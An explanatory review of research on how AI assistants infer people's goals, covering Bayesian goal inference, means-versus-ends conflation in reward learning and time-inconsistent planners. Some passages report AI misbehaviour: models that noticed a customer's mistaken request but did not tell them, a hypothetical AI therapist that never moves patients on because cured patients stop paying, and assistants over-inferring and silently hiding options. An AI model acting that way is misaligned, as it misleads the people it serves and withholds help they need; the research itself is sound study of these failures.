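Next, CLIPS processes the person's words, assuming that people mention only a few important steps of their plan. It therefore picks out steps such as "fetch three forks" and combines them into possible commands. A language model estimates how likely a person would be to express each command in the words the assistant heard. CLIPS weights each estimate by how likely the command is under the plan, then adds up the results to get the probability of the request given that goal.

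Finally, CLIPS combines the prior and the two probabilities with Bayes' rule. With invented numbers, the calculation for the dinner table could go like this:

| Possible goal | Prior | Probability of three plates | Probability of the request | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner for two | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Dinner for three | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Dinner for four | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
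| Sandwiches for three, without cutlery | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Given both the plates and the request, dinner for three is clearly the most likely goal. The plates alone would fit sandwiches for three just as well, and the request alone would fit dinner for any number of people.

CLIPS then chooses the act with the lowest expected loss across all the goals, which may not be the best act for the most likely goal. Suppose each missing or surplus set of cutlery counts as a loss of one unit. The expected loss is 0.30 for bringing three sets and 0.92 for bringing four, so the assistant should bring three. But if a missing set counts as five units, perhaps because the guests are already seated, the expected loss for three sets rises to 1.06 while that for four stays at 0.92, so the assistant should bring four.

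Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person and a robot use coloured keys to reach a gem, and on 25 tasks in a simulated home. They compared it with versions that used only the person's words or only their actions. On the puzzles, they also compared it with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images, and with 100 human participants. The table gives the average probability that each assigned to the person's true goal.

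| Method | Key puzzles | Simulated home |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – |
| Human participants | 0.67 | – |

No method could have scored 1, because some puzzles were ambiguous. CLIPS also gave better help than the other methods. In one puzzle the person asked for one red key but needed two, and CLIPS fetched both, while assistants that took the request literally did not. Across the tests, the other methods' plans were on average 26 to 68 percent longer than those of CLIPS.

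The most informative comparison is with the versions that used only one kind of evidence, because they otherwise worked the same way as CLIPS. GPT-4V's poor result is weak evidence about current models, especially as the puzzles needed spatial reasoning. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) also supports combining the two kinds of evidence. Its earlier model inferred a team's goal as an outside observer, and its estimates correlated closely with people's (0.96). The model inferred goals faster and with more certainty from actions and instructions together than from actions alone.

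CLIPS depends heavily on the assumptions that the person has a sensible plan and is pursuing a goal on the list. If Alice asks for fast food in a weak moment, CLIPS can infer which burger she means, but it cannot represent a plan that she will regret. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that checking every goal, plan and command becomes impractical when there are many of them.

### When nobody can list the goals in advance

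A shopping assistant can't start with a complete list of what its customers might want. One may be allergic to nuts, another may want a cake with edible flowers, and a third may accept only brands that existed in 1955. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to list possible goals in ordinary words during the conversation.

The GOOD system prompts a language model to role-play a person with each goal on the list and measures how probable the user's actual words would be in that role. Someone who wants cocoa is more likely to say "I'd like something sweet" than someone who wants noodles. GOOD then uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule to update how likely each goal is.

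The list also includes an entry called "Unspecified", for which the model simulates a person with no stated goal. If the user asks for something refreshing and the list contains only cocoa and noodles, this entry predicts the user's words best. This suggests the right goal is missing, so the system prompts the language model to propose new ones. The system also deletes goals that the model judges irrelevant or that stay at the bottom of the ranking for several rounds.

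GOOD had mixed results against a version that kept no list of goals and chose its actions from the whole conversation. In a grocery task, a language model judged GOOD's shopping baskets to be better, but human ratings showed no significant difference. In a simulated home, neither the human ratings nor the language model's showed a significant improvement. GOOD did beat a version that kept a list but just asked a language model which goal was most likely, so the probabilities seem to have been useful once there was a list.

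An assistance game is a model in which only the person knows the goals that the assistant should serve. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) lets the list of goals change during the conversation. For example, a person might start with "buy cake ingredients" and later replace it with "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12" and "don't buy dairy".

The new version of GOOD replaces role-play with a tournament. A language model compares two sets of goals at a time and judges which fits the conversation better. A win adds two points to a set's wins and a loss adds two to its losses, while a tie adds one point to the wins of both sets or to the losses of both. With one point added to each total at the start, the estimated win rate is:

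wins / (wins + losses)

The assistant acts on a set of goals when the set's win rate exceeds 85 percent and the estimate is precise enough. Two straight wins give 5/6, or 83 percent, which is too low, but three give 7/8, or 88 percent, which is high enough. A high win rate only means that a set of goals beats the others on the list, so the least bad set can still win when all of them are wrong.

Human raters preferred GOOD to a baseline assistant that used the whole conversation. They rated GOOD's grocery baskets 75 percent, compared with 65 percent for the baseline, and its work in the simulated home 63 percent, compared with 44 percent. A simpler version of GOOD, which asked the language model to pick the most likely goals, did about as well with human raters. With a different language model, the simpler version only tied with the baseline on groceries and took 43 minutes per run instead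 of 4.

Better inference may not be the only reason for the larger gain in the simulated home. The baseline often got stuck in long conversations or repeated useless actions, and a written list of goals could have helped it stay on task even if it already understood the user. Language models also played all the users, working from written profiles of their preferences, whereas real customers may contradict themselves or forget to mention a nut allergy. Still, an explicit list has the advantage that a user can read and correct it.

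### How often models guess correctly

A person's history can help when the present situation is ambiguous. Someone who highlights a technical term in an article might want its definition, its origins or a comparison with similar terms. In *IntPro*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on highlighted passages, social media posts and lines of dialogue, each labelled with the intent behind it.

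Without any history, Google's Gemini-3-flash chose the right label for 32 percent of the highlights, 41 percent of the lines and 46 percent of the posts. With similar cases from the same person's past, these figures rose to 40, 46 and 68 percent. Smaller models that the researchers trained for the task did better, and the best reached 51, 70 and 80 percent. The trained models also learned when to consult the history, which worked better than always or never consulting it. However, a person's past habits can mislead an assistant when the situation is different.

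Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested the task of finding several goals that a user left out, which is harder than choosing one label from a short list. In their example, a customer asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account, which leaves the customer overdrawn.

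The experiments used five kinds of planning puzzle, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. A simulated person had between two and six goals, some of which they hadn't told the robot, and held false beliefs about the robot's situation. A language model received the stated goals, the plan that the person expected the robot to follow, and the differences between the person's beliefs and reality. It then had to name all the person's goals.

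Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model, found between 44 and 75 percent of the hidden goals, depending on the puzzle. But only 12 to 52 percent of its answers were fully correct, meaning that they included every goal and no others. For Gemma-4-26B, that range was 4 to 31 percent. About 11 percent of Qwen's answers and 17 percent of Gemma's included goals that the person didn't have. A third model, Mistral-Small-24B, added such goals in 82 percent of its answers to the block puzzles.

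None of the models asked a question without being told to. A second experiment required them to ask, and another language model answered on the person's behalf. On the block puzzles, Gemma's share of hidden goals found rose from 33 to 66 percent. But across all the puzzles, Gemma now added unwanted goals to 33 percent of its answers, and Qwen to 36 percent. On one kind of puzzle, Qwen's share of fully correct answers fell from 52 to 37 percent. The simulated person sometimes gave false or confusing answers, which may partly explain these problems.

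All these models were fairly small, so the strongest assistants might do better. Common sense is also much less useful in these puzzles than in everyday life. An assistant can guess that a customer doesn't want to be overdrawn, but it has no similar basis for guessing that someone wants block 3 on top of block 4.

### Inferring too much

An assistant that infers goals a person doesn't have can serve them as badly as one that takes every request literally, though researchers often present goal inference as a way to avoid literalism. Suppose Alice has four goals for dinner. One assistant finds two of them and adds none of its own. Another finds all four but also wrongly decides that she wants smaller portions and a weekly delivery of vitamins. A test that counted only how many of Alice's goals each assistant found would score the second one higher, even though she would have to cancel the vitamins.

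The harm from a wrong guess depends partly on what the assistant does with it. An assistant that wrongly infers that someone cares about a vase will usually just take a slightly longer route, but one that wrongly infers a task may spend money or alter things that the person liked as they were. Shah and colleagues worried that a robot might perform a task it had inferred instead of the one its owner had set, even though their own robot's apple picking was a success. An assistant therefore needs stronger evidence to start an unrequested task than to take extra care with a requested one.

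This rule has exceptions, because an inferred prohibition can also be intrusive. If Alice orders two salads and an assistant concludes that she must never have burgers and hides them from the menu, it has inferred too much, even though it hasn't started a new task.

Over-inference can also be harder to notice than literalism. Someone who gets no forks will ask for them. But if an assistant silently leaves out every restaurant it considers unhealthy, Alice may never learn that her favourite one was open.

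### What companies tell their assistants

AI companies now publish guidance on how their assistants should interpret requests. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that helpfulness doesn't mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions".

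The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 distinguishes between a user's immediate desires (the specific outcomes they ask for), their final goals (the deeper motives behind the request), and background requirements (the unstated standards a good answer should meet). It also warns against reading immediate desires too literally or too liberally. When Alice orders fast food, the burger is her immediate desire, better health may be a final goal, and a hot meal at a normal price is a background requirement.

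OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the default behaviours in the first version, from 2024. They include asking clarifying questions when necessary and being "as helpful as possible without overstepping". The 2025 revision tells the assistant to follow explicit instructions and address what they reasonably imply, without overstepping. Both companies therefore warn against inferring too much as well as too little.

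These documents describe what the companies intend and are not evidence of what their models do. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, but Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the 2025 revision, reported early tests of how well the company's models followed the spec. The models had improved over time but still needed to improve in some areas. Because the tests covered the spec's principles across a broad range of situations, even a high overall score wouldn't show that a model is good at working out what a user has left unsaid.

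## Telling means from ends

An assistant can correctly infer what a person wants without knowing why they want it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a woman, also called Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. She makes the same choice in both cases but needs different help. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier kind of ice cream if she would have enjoyed that more.

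If a person eats vegetables for her health, an assistant that mistakes eating them for a goal in itself can still predict her dinners perfectly until something changes, such as a healthy ice cream coming on the market.

### Why a choice reflects both reward and value

People who compare short episodes, as contractors do in RLHF, probably consider both the rewards in each episode and the value of the state it leads to. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of someone comparing excerpts from chess games. The person cares only about winning, but may still choose an excerpt in which their side captures the queen, because they expect it to lead to a win. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, a person scores an episode by adding up the rewards during it and the value they place on the state where it ends:

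score = r(first state) + … + r(last state but one) + V(final state)

The person then chooses between episodes using the Boltzmann formula, with these scores as the utilities and β = 1. The value V depends on what the person believes will happen next, even if that belief is wrong.

The standard model in RLHF has the same form but leaves out V, so it assumes that people judge an episode only by the rewards within it. If they also look ahead, the fitted rewards make up for the missing term. In the earlier dinner example, the burger scored 3 + 5 = 8 and the salad 1 + 8 = 9, so Alice chooses the salad with probability 0.73. An assistant that fits the standard model to many such choices will conclude that the salad's reward is 1 higher than the burger's, when it is actually 2 lower.

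Marklund and colleagues prove that the fitted reward can consist entirely of value. Suppose every comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, and a chain of comparisons links every state to every other. The reward of the shared starting state cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states where the steps end. The standard model explains the same choice by a difference in reward between those states. With unlimited data, the best fit is therefore

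fitted reward of a state = value of that state + a constant

The constant makes no difference to which behaviour scores best. With longer episodes, the fitted reward becomes a mixture of reward and value.

There is some evidence that people look ahead when they compare episodes. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) collected people's comparisons of short episodes in a simple simulated world. They predicted these comparisons better with a model based on regret than with the standard model, which counts only what happens within each episode. Regret measures how far an episode's decisions fall short of the best possible ones, and takes into account the value of its start and end states. The paper illustrates the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit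 it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains damage, so the standard model favours the first, though most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

### How a small error can become a large one

Marklund and colleagues constructed an example in which even a slight confusion of means with ends leads to the worst possible result. In other cases, treating a means as an end can be harmless or even useful. A person who eats vegetables for her health will often be pleased to get vegetables, and programmers sometimes deliberately reward a learning program for intermediate steps because it then learns faster.

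They call the confusion conflation and measure its degree, written here as d, with the formula

fitted reward = (1 − d) × true reward + d × value

The formula applies after stretching or shifting the fitted reward, which does not change the behaviour it favours. At d = 0 the fitted reward is correct, and at d = 1 it is the value function, as in the theorem.

The example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. When it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1, and can stay there or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the intrinsic goal, which has a large reward M, and then returns to the common state. For instance, the common state could be ordinary life with a toothache that keeps coming back, the instrumental goal could be a dentist's waiting room, and the intrinsic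 goal could be the relief after treatment. In this case, ε is small because appointments are hard to get.

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. The right policy is to always move on. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns −1 + 100 = 99, or about 0.97 per step.

Suppose the agent has learned the correct rewards except for the waiting room, which it believes has a reward of 5. By its estimates, a full cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the waiting room earns 5 per step.

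| Policy | Average reward the agent expects | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 5 | −1 |

The agent therefore stays in the waiting room forever, and no policy does worse. The false reward was 5, but anything above about 0.99 would have the same effect. The waiting room's value is about 97 higher than that of ordinary life, so a degree of conflation of only about 0.02 is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation, however small, traps the agent if M is large enough and ε small enough.

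The error is this severe when high-reward states are hard to visit often and the agent can often visit other states that have high value but well-below-average reward. Alice's dinners don't clearly meet either condition. She can have a dinner she enjoys every evening, and a salad is probably not much less enjoyable than her average dinner. An assistant that confuses means with ends when planning her dinners will mostly serve her duller food than necessary.

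Some tasks make it easier for an AI to mistake a means for an end. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to fetching a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent, trained on a learned reward function in 2018, that climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer periods. If the AI has learned that a short period of resistance is rewarding in itself, it may never move on to longer ones, particularly because a cured patient would stop coming and the rewards would end.

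The therapist example is hypothetical, and the agent on the ladder only lost a game. Marklund and colleagues say their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and that real learned rewards probably won't be an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect similar problems in more complex settings but leave a general theorem to future work. A company would notice and correct an AI therapist that never cured anyone, though the AI might then settle on another intermediate step.

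A closely related mistake does much less damage. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that if people judge episodes by regret, the standard model learns an approximation of each action's advantage, or how much worse the action is than the best one available in the same state. The best action always has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one, so an agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still behaves perfectly. In the waiting room, staying put would have an advantage of −1.97, so the agent would go in to see the dentist.

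Learned advantages are never exact, however. If errors make the advantages add up to more than zero over a series of actions that ends where it began, the agent may repeat the series indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues cite this paper's finding that agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly on some tasks.

### Learning rewards and values separately

One remedy is to fit both a reward function and a value function to people's choices. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the fitted reward function then captures the person's goals, even if the person has false beliefs about how to achieve them. The proof assumes that a reward function can represent the person's preferences about the whole future, and that the person judges each episode by the future they imagine following it.

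To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on the other corners. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons, a lot for such a small grid, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

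The method learned faster when both episodes ended on the same square, because the value of the final state then cancelled out. An assistant could use the same idea by asking Alice which dinner she would choose if salads and burgers were equally healthy. If she still picks the salad, she probably likes it. But her answer to a hypothetical question may not match what she would do.

This model also works if people don't look ahead, because it can set every value to zero. But neither this model nor the alternatives that Marklund and Van Roy considered will reliably recover the goals of people who judge by advantage and have false beliefs about the world.

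Another remedy is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to pick up a box big enough for storing toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so the robot may learn to prefer red boxes. A short explanation, such as "because it is larger", removes the ambiguity.

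ReCouPLe uses a language model to turn a person's explanation of a preference into a direction in the mathematical space that represents episodes. It splits each episode into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder, and trains the reward model to predict the person's preference from the first part. The researchers tested this with simulated cubes whose colours they swapped after training. On one task using camera images, a standard reward model chose correctly only 17 percent of the time after the swap, because it still relied on colour, while ReCouPLe did so 71 percent of the time. In a version without images, ReCouPLe reached 78 percent accuracy with explanations for only a quarter of the comparisons, compared with 54 percent for a standard model.

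The researchers generated the explanations automatically, so they were more reliable than people's own explanations would be. Alice might say she chose the salad for her health when it was also the cheapest thing on the menu. An explanation can also name another means rather than an end. For example, the toy owner wants a large box only so that the toys will fit.

### Predicting wishes from reasons

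David Hume observed that if you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to stay healthy, and if you ask why he wants that, he will say sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a further reason. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that such chains of reasons could solve what he calls the value generalisation problem. The problem is that people care about far more outcomes than their actions can reveal, so an assistant has to predict most of their wishes from a small sample.

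For example, de Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way, because the cousin presumably wants other things, such as staying healthy.

Companies can sometimes predict untested preferences from data about other people, as Spotify does with music. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work for wishes that depend heavily on someone's personal circumstances, or for events that have never happened. The problem grows with an AI's abilities. A system that only picks the next song has to predict a person's taste in songs, but one that could cause a new kind of catastrophe has to predict that the person wouldn't want it.

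He proposes calculating how much a person wants an outcome o from its own reward and its effects on other outcomes they care about:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes

In its simple form, the impact on an outcome x comes to

Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x if o happens) − P(x if it doesn't))

In his example, a woman called Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. Suppose having flu is 50 units worse for her than not having it, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. The impact is 50 × 0.06 = 3. If a sore arm is worth −1 to her, vaccination is worth 2 overall. An assistant can use the same figures to predict how she would feel about sharing an office with a sick colleague. If that raised her risk from 10 to 30 percent, it would be worth −10, so she might want to work from home.

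An assistant that had learned only that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding could not make this prediction. De Font-Reaulx blames this on the common practice of representing what people want with a utility function. Such a function can show that Miriam wants both to be vaccinated and to avoid flu, but not that she wants to be vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu.

Goals that began as means are a harder test for his proposal. John Stuart Mill pointed out in 1861 that people first want money for what it can buy but may come to want it for its own sake. The psychologist Gordon Allport later called this functional autonomy. Suppose Alice takes up running for her health. At first, running has a reward of −2 and an impact on her health of 5, so it is worth 3 to her. After a year she loves it, and the reward has risen to 4. Her doctor then tells her that she now gets all the exercise she needs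 from cycling to work, which reduces the impact of running to zero. Running is now worth 4 to her, but an assistant that remembers only her original reason will value it at −2 and clear it from her calendar.

The formula can represent this change as a rise in r(o), but it can't predict the change, so the assistant has to notice that Alice keeps running after her reason for it has gone. An assistant that treated running as an intrinsic goal from the start would have been right only in the second year. When a reason disappears, asking Alice whether she still wants to run is therefore safer than assuming she doesn't.

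This weakness matters less for the untested outcomes that de Font-Reaulx mainly has in mind, since nobody has had time to grow attached to something that has never happened. Even then, people may have an immediate reaction that their other goals don't explain, such as disgust at a harmless insect. A mistake about someone's reasons can also lead to other mistakes. If an assistant wrongly believes that Alice eats salad to lose weight, it will make wrong predictions about her portions, snacks and holidays. De Font-Reaulx proposes his formula but doesn't test it on data.

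### Routines that look like goals

An observer can also mistake means for ends because people plan in large chunks. Someone crossing a city usually chooses between familiar routines, such as walking or taking a taxi, and may not think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if it would be faster. If they take a taxi, an observer who assumes they considered every option may conclude that they enjoy riding in taxis.

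*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) was an early attempt to correct for this. In its model, a person uses the Boltzmann formula to choose between single steps and whole routines. The observer sees only the steps, so the algorithm adds up the probabilities of every way of grouping them into routines.

They first tried it on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares. Up to five squares were free to enter, perhaps because the driver liked those streets, and the algorithm had to infer which ones from five trips. The driver knew a few fixed routes that didn't quite match the passengers' destinations. For instance, he might drive to his workplace and then on to a nearby landmark. Standard Bayesian inference, which treated every detour as evidence of what he liked, gave the true reward function a probability of less than 0.03. The new algorithm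 gave it 0.55 without being given the routes in advance. When the researchers did supply the routes, the standard method gave the true reward function a lower probability with each extra trip.

Cundy and Filan then used data from thousands of games of Wikispeedia, in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Players often head for a well-connected article first, such as "United States" or "Europe". Using only the first part of a player's path, the algorithm had to distinguish the player's target from another article equally far away. Including routes to common articles raised average accuracy from 62 to 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model fitted best with about 150 such routes. The model did about as well as an earlier method based on the similarity of the articles' text, but worse than one with hand-designed features.

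The gain in Wikispeedia was modest, and the method doesn't scale well, because the number of ways to group steps into routines grows exponentially. Later systems avoid such exhaustive searches. GOOD, for example, has a language model propose a short list of likely goals. The result then depends on whether language models can distinguish a person's underlying goals from the surface details of their choices.

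### Do language models find the deeper goal?

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. By coincidence, all these doctors specialise in family medicine. A good assistant would recommend other doctors who explain things well, whatever their specialty, while a poor one would recommend more family doctors.

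Their benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who always prefers, say, an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The styles are then swapped, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm and writes informally or one that is fair and writes formally. The model has generalised the value if it picks the first tool and the style if it picks the second.

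The nine models picked the option that matched the value 30 percent of the time on average, and all did worse than chance. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to generalise the deeper value raised the average to 33 percent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

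These scores are hard to interpret because the value and the style explained the user's earlier choices equally well. The test measures which explanation the models favour, and a user might care more about the style. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-matching option isn't always reasonable, and that having the value and style coincide perfectly is a worst case. In a separate check, human participants who were told which value the user preferred picked the matching option 91 percent of the time. Language models also did well when told which values the options expressed, so their main difficulty seems to be recognising the value on their own. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

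A model that predicts a person's choices well may still be wrong about what they value. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for representing different people's preferences, warns that a pattern that predicts comparisons may not reflect a stable value. It recommends checking whether the pattern also holds for new questions and asking people whether the pattern's label fits.

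More recent models still have trouble when a user suggests the wrong means. In what programmers call the XY problem, someone asks for help with their attempted solution, X, instead of their actual problem, Y. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks how to install a louder stereo because the engine has an alarming rattle. It tests models by adding a plausible but misleading suggestion to tasks from six existing benchmarks, including fixing software and helping airline customers. The original task stays in the request, so the models don't have to guess the user's goal.

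All five models did worse on most of the benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop, from 67 to 36 percent of tasks solved on a test of command-line work. GPT 5.5 lost between 16 and 24 percent of its original score, depending on the benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost between 6 and 16 percent. A general warning about the XY problem reduced the three Gemini models' losses on most benchmarks but didn't eliminate them. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash's loss in customer service fell from 37 to 20 percent.

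The models often recognised the bad advice. In the customer service tests, their private reasoning expressed disagreement with the customer in 92 percent of conversations on average. But in roughly a quarter to a third of the cases where the Gemini models recognised the problem, they did not tell the customer. If Alice asks for a Caesar salad to lower her blood pressure, noticing that the dressing is salty doesn't help her if the assistant orders the salad without telling her.

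## Learning from choices that contradict each other

Someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit makes the same choice thousands of times. A learner that treats mistakes as random noise will predict the next cigarette very well and conclude that the person prefers smoking to good health. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses this example to argue that a learner needs a model of how people make mistakes. With such a model, the learner can infer a different goal from the same behaviour.

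### Discounting that reverses a preference

One systematic error is time inconsistency, the pattern in the Amsterdam experiment, where people planned to eat fruit and then took chocolate. A common model of it is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for only a fraction of its full worth:

weight = 1 / (1 + kd)

The constant k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth 110 / 2 = $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth 110 / 32 = $3.44, while $100 in 30 days is worth 100 / 31 = $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, they face the first choice again and take the $100.

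The preference reverses because a day's wait halves the value of an immediate reward but takes only about 3 percent off a reward that is already a month away. The person changes their mind nine days before the first payment, when each sum is worth $10 to them. Few people are this impatient, but any k above 0.1 reverses the preference between these two sums. Under exponential discounting, the traditional assumption in economics, each day of delay removes the same percentage of a reward's value, so the ranking never changes as the payments approach.

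### Naive and sophisticated planners

Impatient people's choices also depend on whether they foresee their own impatience. A naive planner assumes that their future self will share their present preferences, while a sophisticated planner predicts that their preferences will change and plans around it.

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a map of a small neighbourhood that has a vegetarian café and two identical branches of a donut shop. The shortest route to the café passes the farther branch. Each meal has one effect on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a donut is worth 10 at first and then −9, while a meal at the café is worth 4 and then 6. With k = 1 per step, the options have these values:

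| Option | Value at the start | Value one step from the farther branch |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut branch, 2 steps from the start | 1.08 | – |
| Farther donut branch, 3 steps | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| Café by the direct route, 6 steps | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| Café by a detour, 7 steps | 1.17 | – |

The naive walker sets out for the café by the direct route, changes their mind next to the farther branch and has a donut. The sophisticated walker knows that the direct route will end in a donut, which they value at only 0.70 when they set out, so they take the detour and reach the café. If there were no detour, they would go to the nearer branch, because they prefer a donut after a short walk to the same donut after a long one. They would take the direct route only if they liked the café enough to be sure of resisting the donut.

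*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds a resolute planner, who sticks to the preferences they had at the start. This walker would go past the donuts to the café. The paper proves that all three planners behave optimally under exponential discounting, so the distinction matters only for people whose preferences shift with time.

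### Inferring tastes, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues use this model to infer what a walker wants from the route they take. Each candidate explanation specifies how much the person likes each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how steeply they discount, how random their choices are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or do not discount at all. The algorithm calculates how probable the observed walk would be under each combination, using the Boltzmann formula with discounted values, and then applies Bayes' rule.

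The result is a joint posterior, which gives a probability to each whole combination. The parts can't be judged separately because they depend on one another. For example, someone who just wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer branch, so the walker who ended up at the farther one either chooses very randomly or is naive. A naive walker must like the café more than donuts, or they wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that they could resist the donuts on the way.

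The detour is harder to interpret because it passes a closed noodle shop. The walker may have been avoiding donuts, or may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. The detour is evidence about noodles only if the walker believed the shop was open, in which case they probably like noodles a lot.

The walker's liking for the café must also be moderate relative to their impatience. If they cared little for the café, they would have gone straight to the nearer donut branch, and if they loved it, they could have safely taken the direct route.

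In one example, the same person goes out three times, ending up at the donut shop twice and taking a detour to the café once. A learner without a model of time inconsistency concludes that the person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The new model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. Someone who wants to eat at the café and expects to be tempted by donuts on the direct route has good reason to take the detour, and could easily end up with donuts on other days. The probability rises if the prior makes very random choices less likely.

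An assistant could look for similar detours in Alice's behaviour. Suppose she orders burgers at the last minute on two evenings, then on the third day orders a salad at noon for delivery at seven. Although she ordered burgers more often, the early salad order suggests that she doesn't trust herself to choose at dinner time.

### Do people reason the same way?

Evans and colleagues compared their model's conclusions with those of human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either the naive walk or the detour, after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the naive walk and to avoiding temptation for the detour. The alternatives included a wish for variety, a liking for donuts and a liking for long walks.

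The second experiment left out the earlier walks and didn't tell the judges whether the walker knew which restaurants were open. Thirty-one people explained the naive walk in their own words, and 40 explained the detour. The judges now mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. One, for example, suggested that the walker didn't know about the closer donut shop. The model also ranked temptation below these explanations, because temptation produces such walks only if the walker's tastes fall within a narrow range.

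In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three outings that included two trips to the donut shop. Fifty-four percent thought the walker preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. Evans and colleagues stress that this is a majority, but with so few people it is hard to distinguish from an even split.

These results suggest that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, which doesn't prove that either are right. The walkers were figures on a map, so they had no real tastes to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement. The second experiment also suggests that an assistant shouldn't assume temptation after a single burger without some other sign that the person wanted something else, such as Alice's request for help with eating better.

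### Plans that fail

People also miss their goals because planning is difficult. Alice might buy dried beans for a chilli, discover at seven in the evening that they need to soak overnight, and order a pizza. She ordered it because she hadn't planned ahead, not because she gave in to temptation, so a reminder to soak the beans would help her more than encouragement to resist pizza.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for inferring goals from plans like this. In one example, a player in a maze wants one of three gems. Each key opens only one door, and the player needs two more keys to reach the blue gem. The player uses the first key on the nearest door instead of collecting the other two, and gets stuck. The player never reaches a gem, but an observer can still tell that they wanted the blue one.

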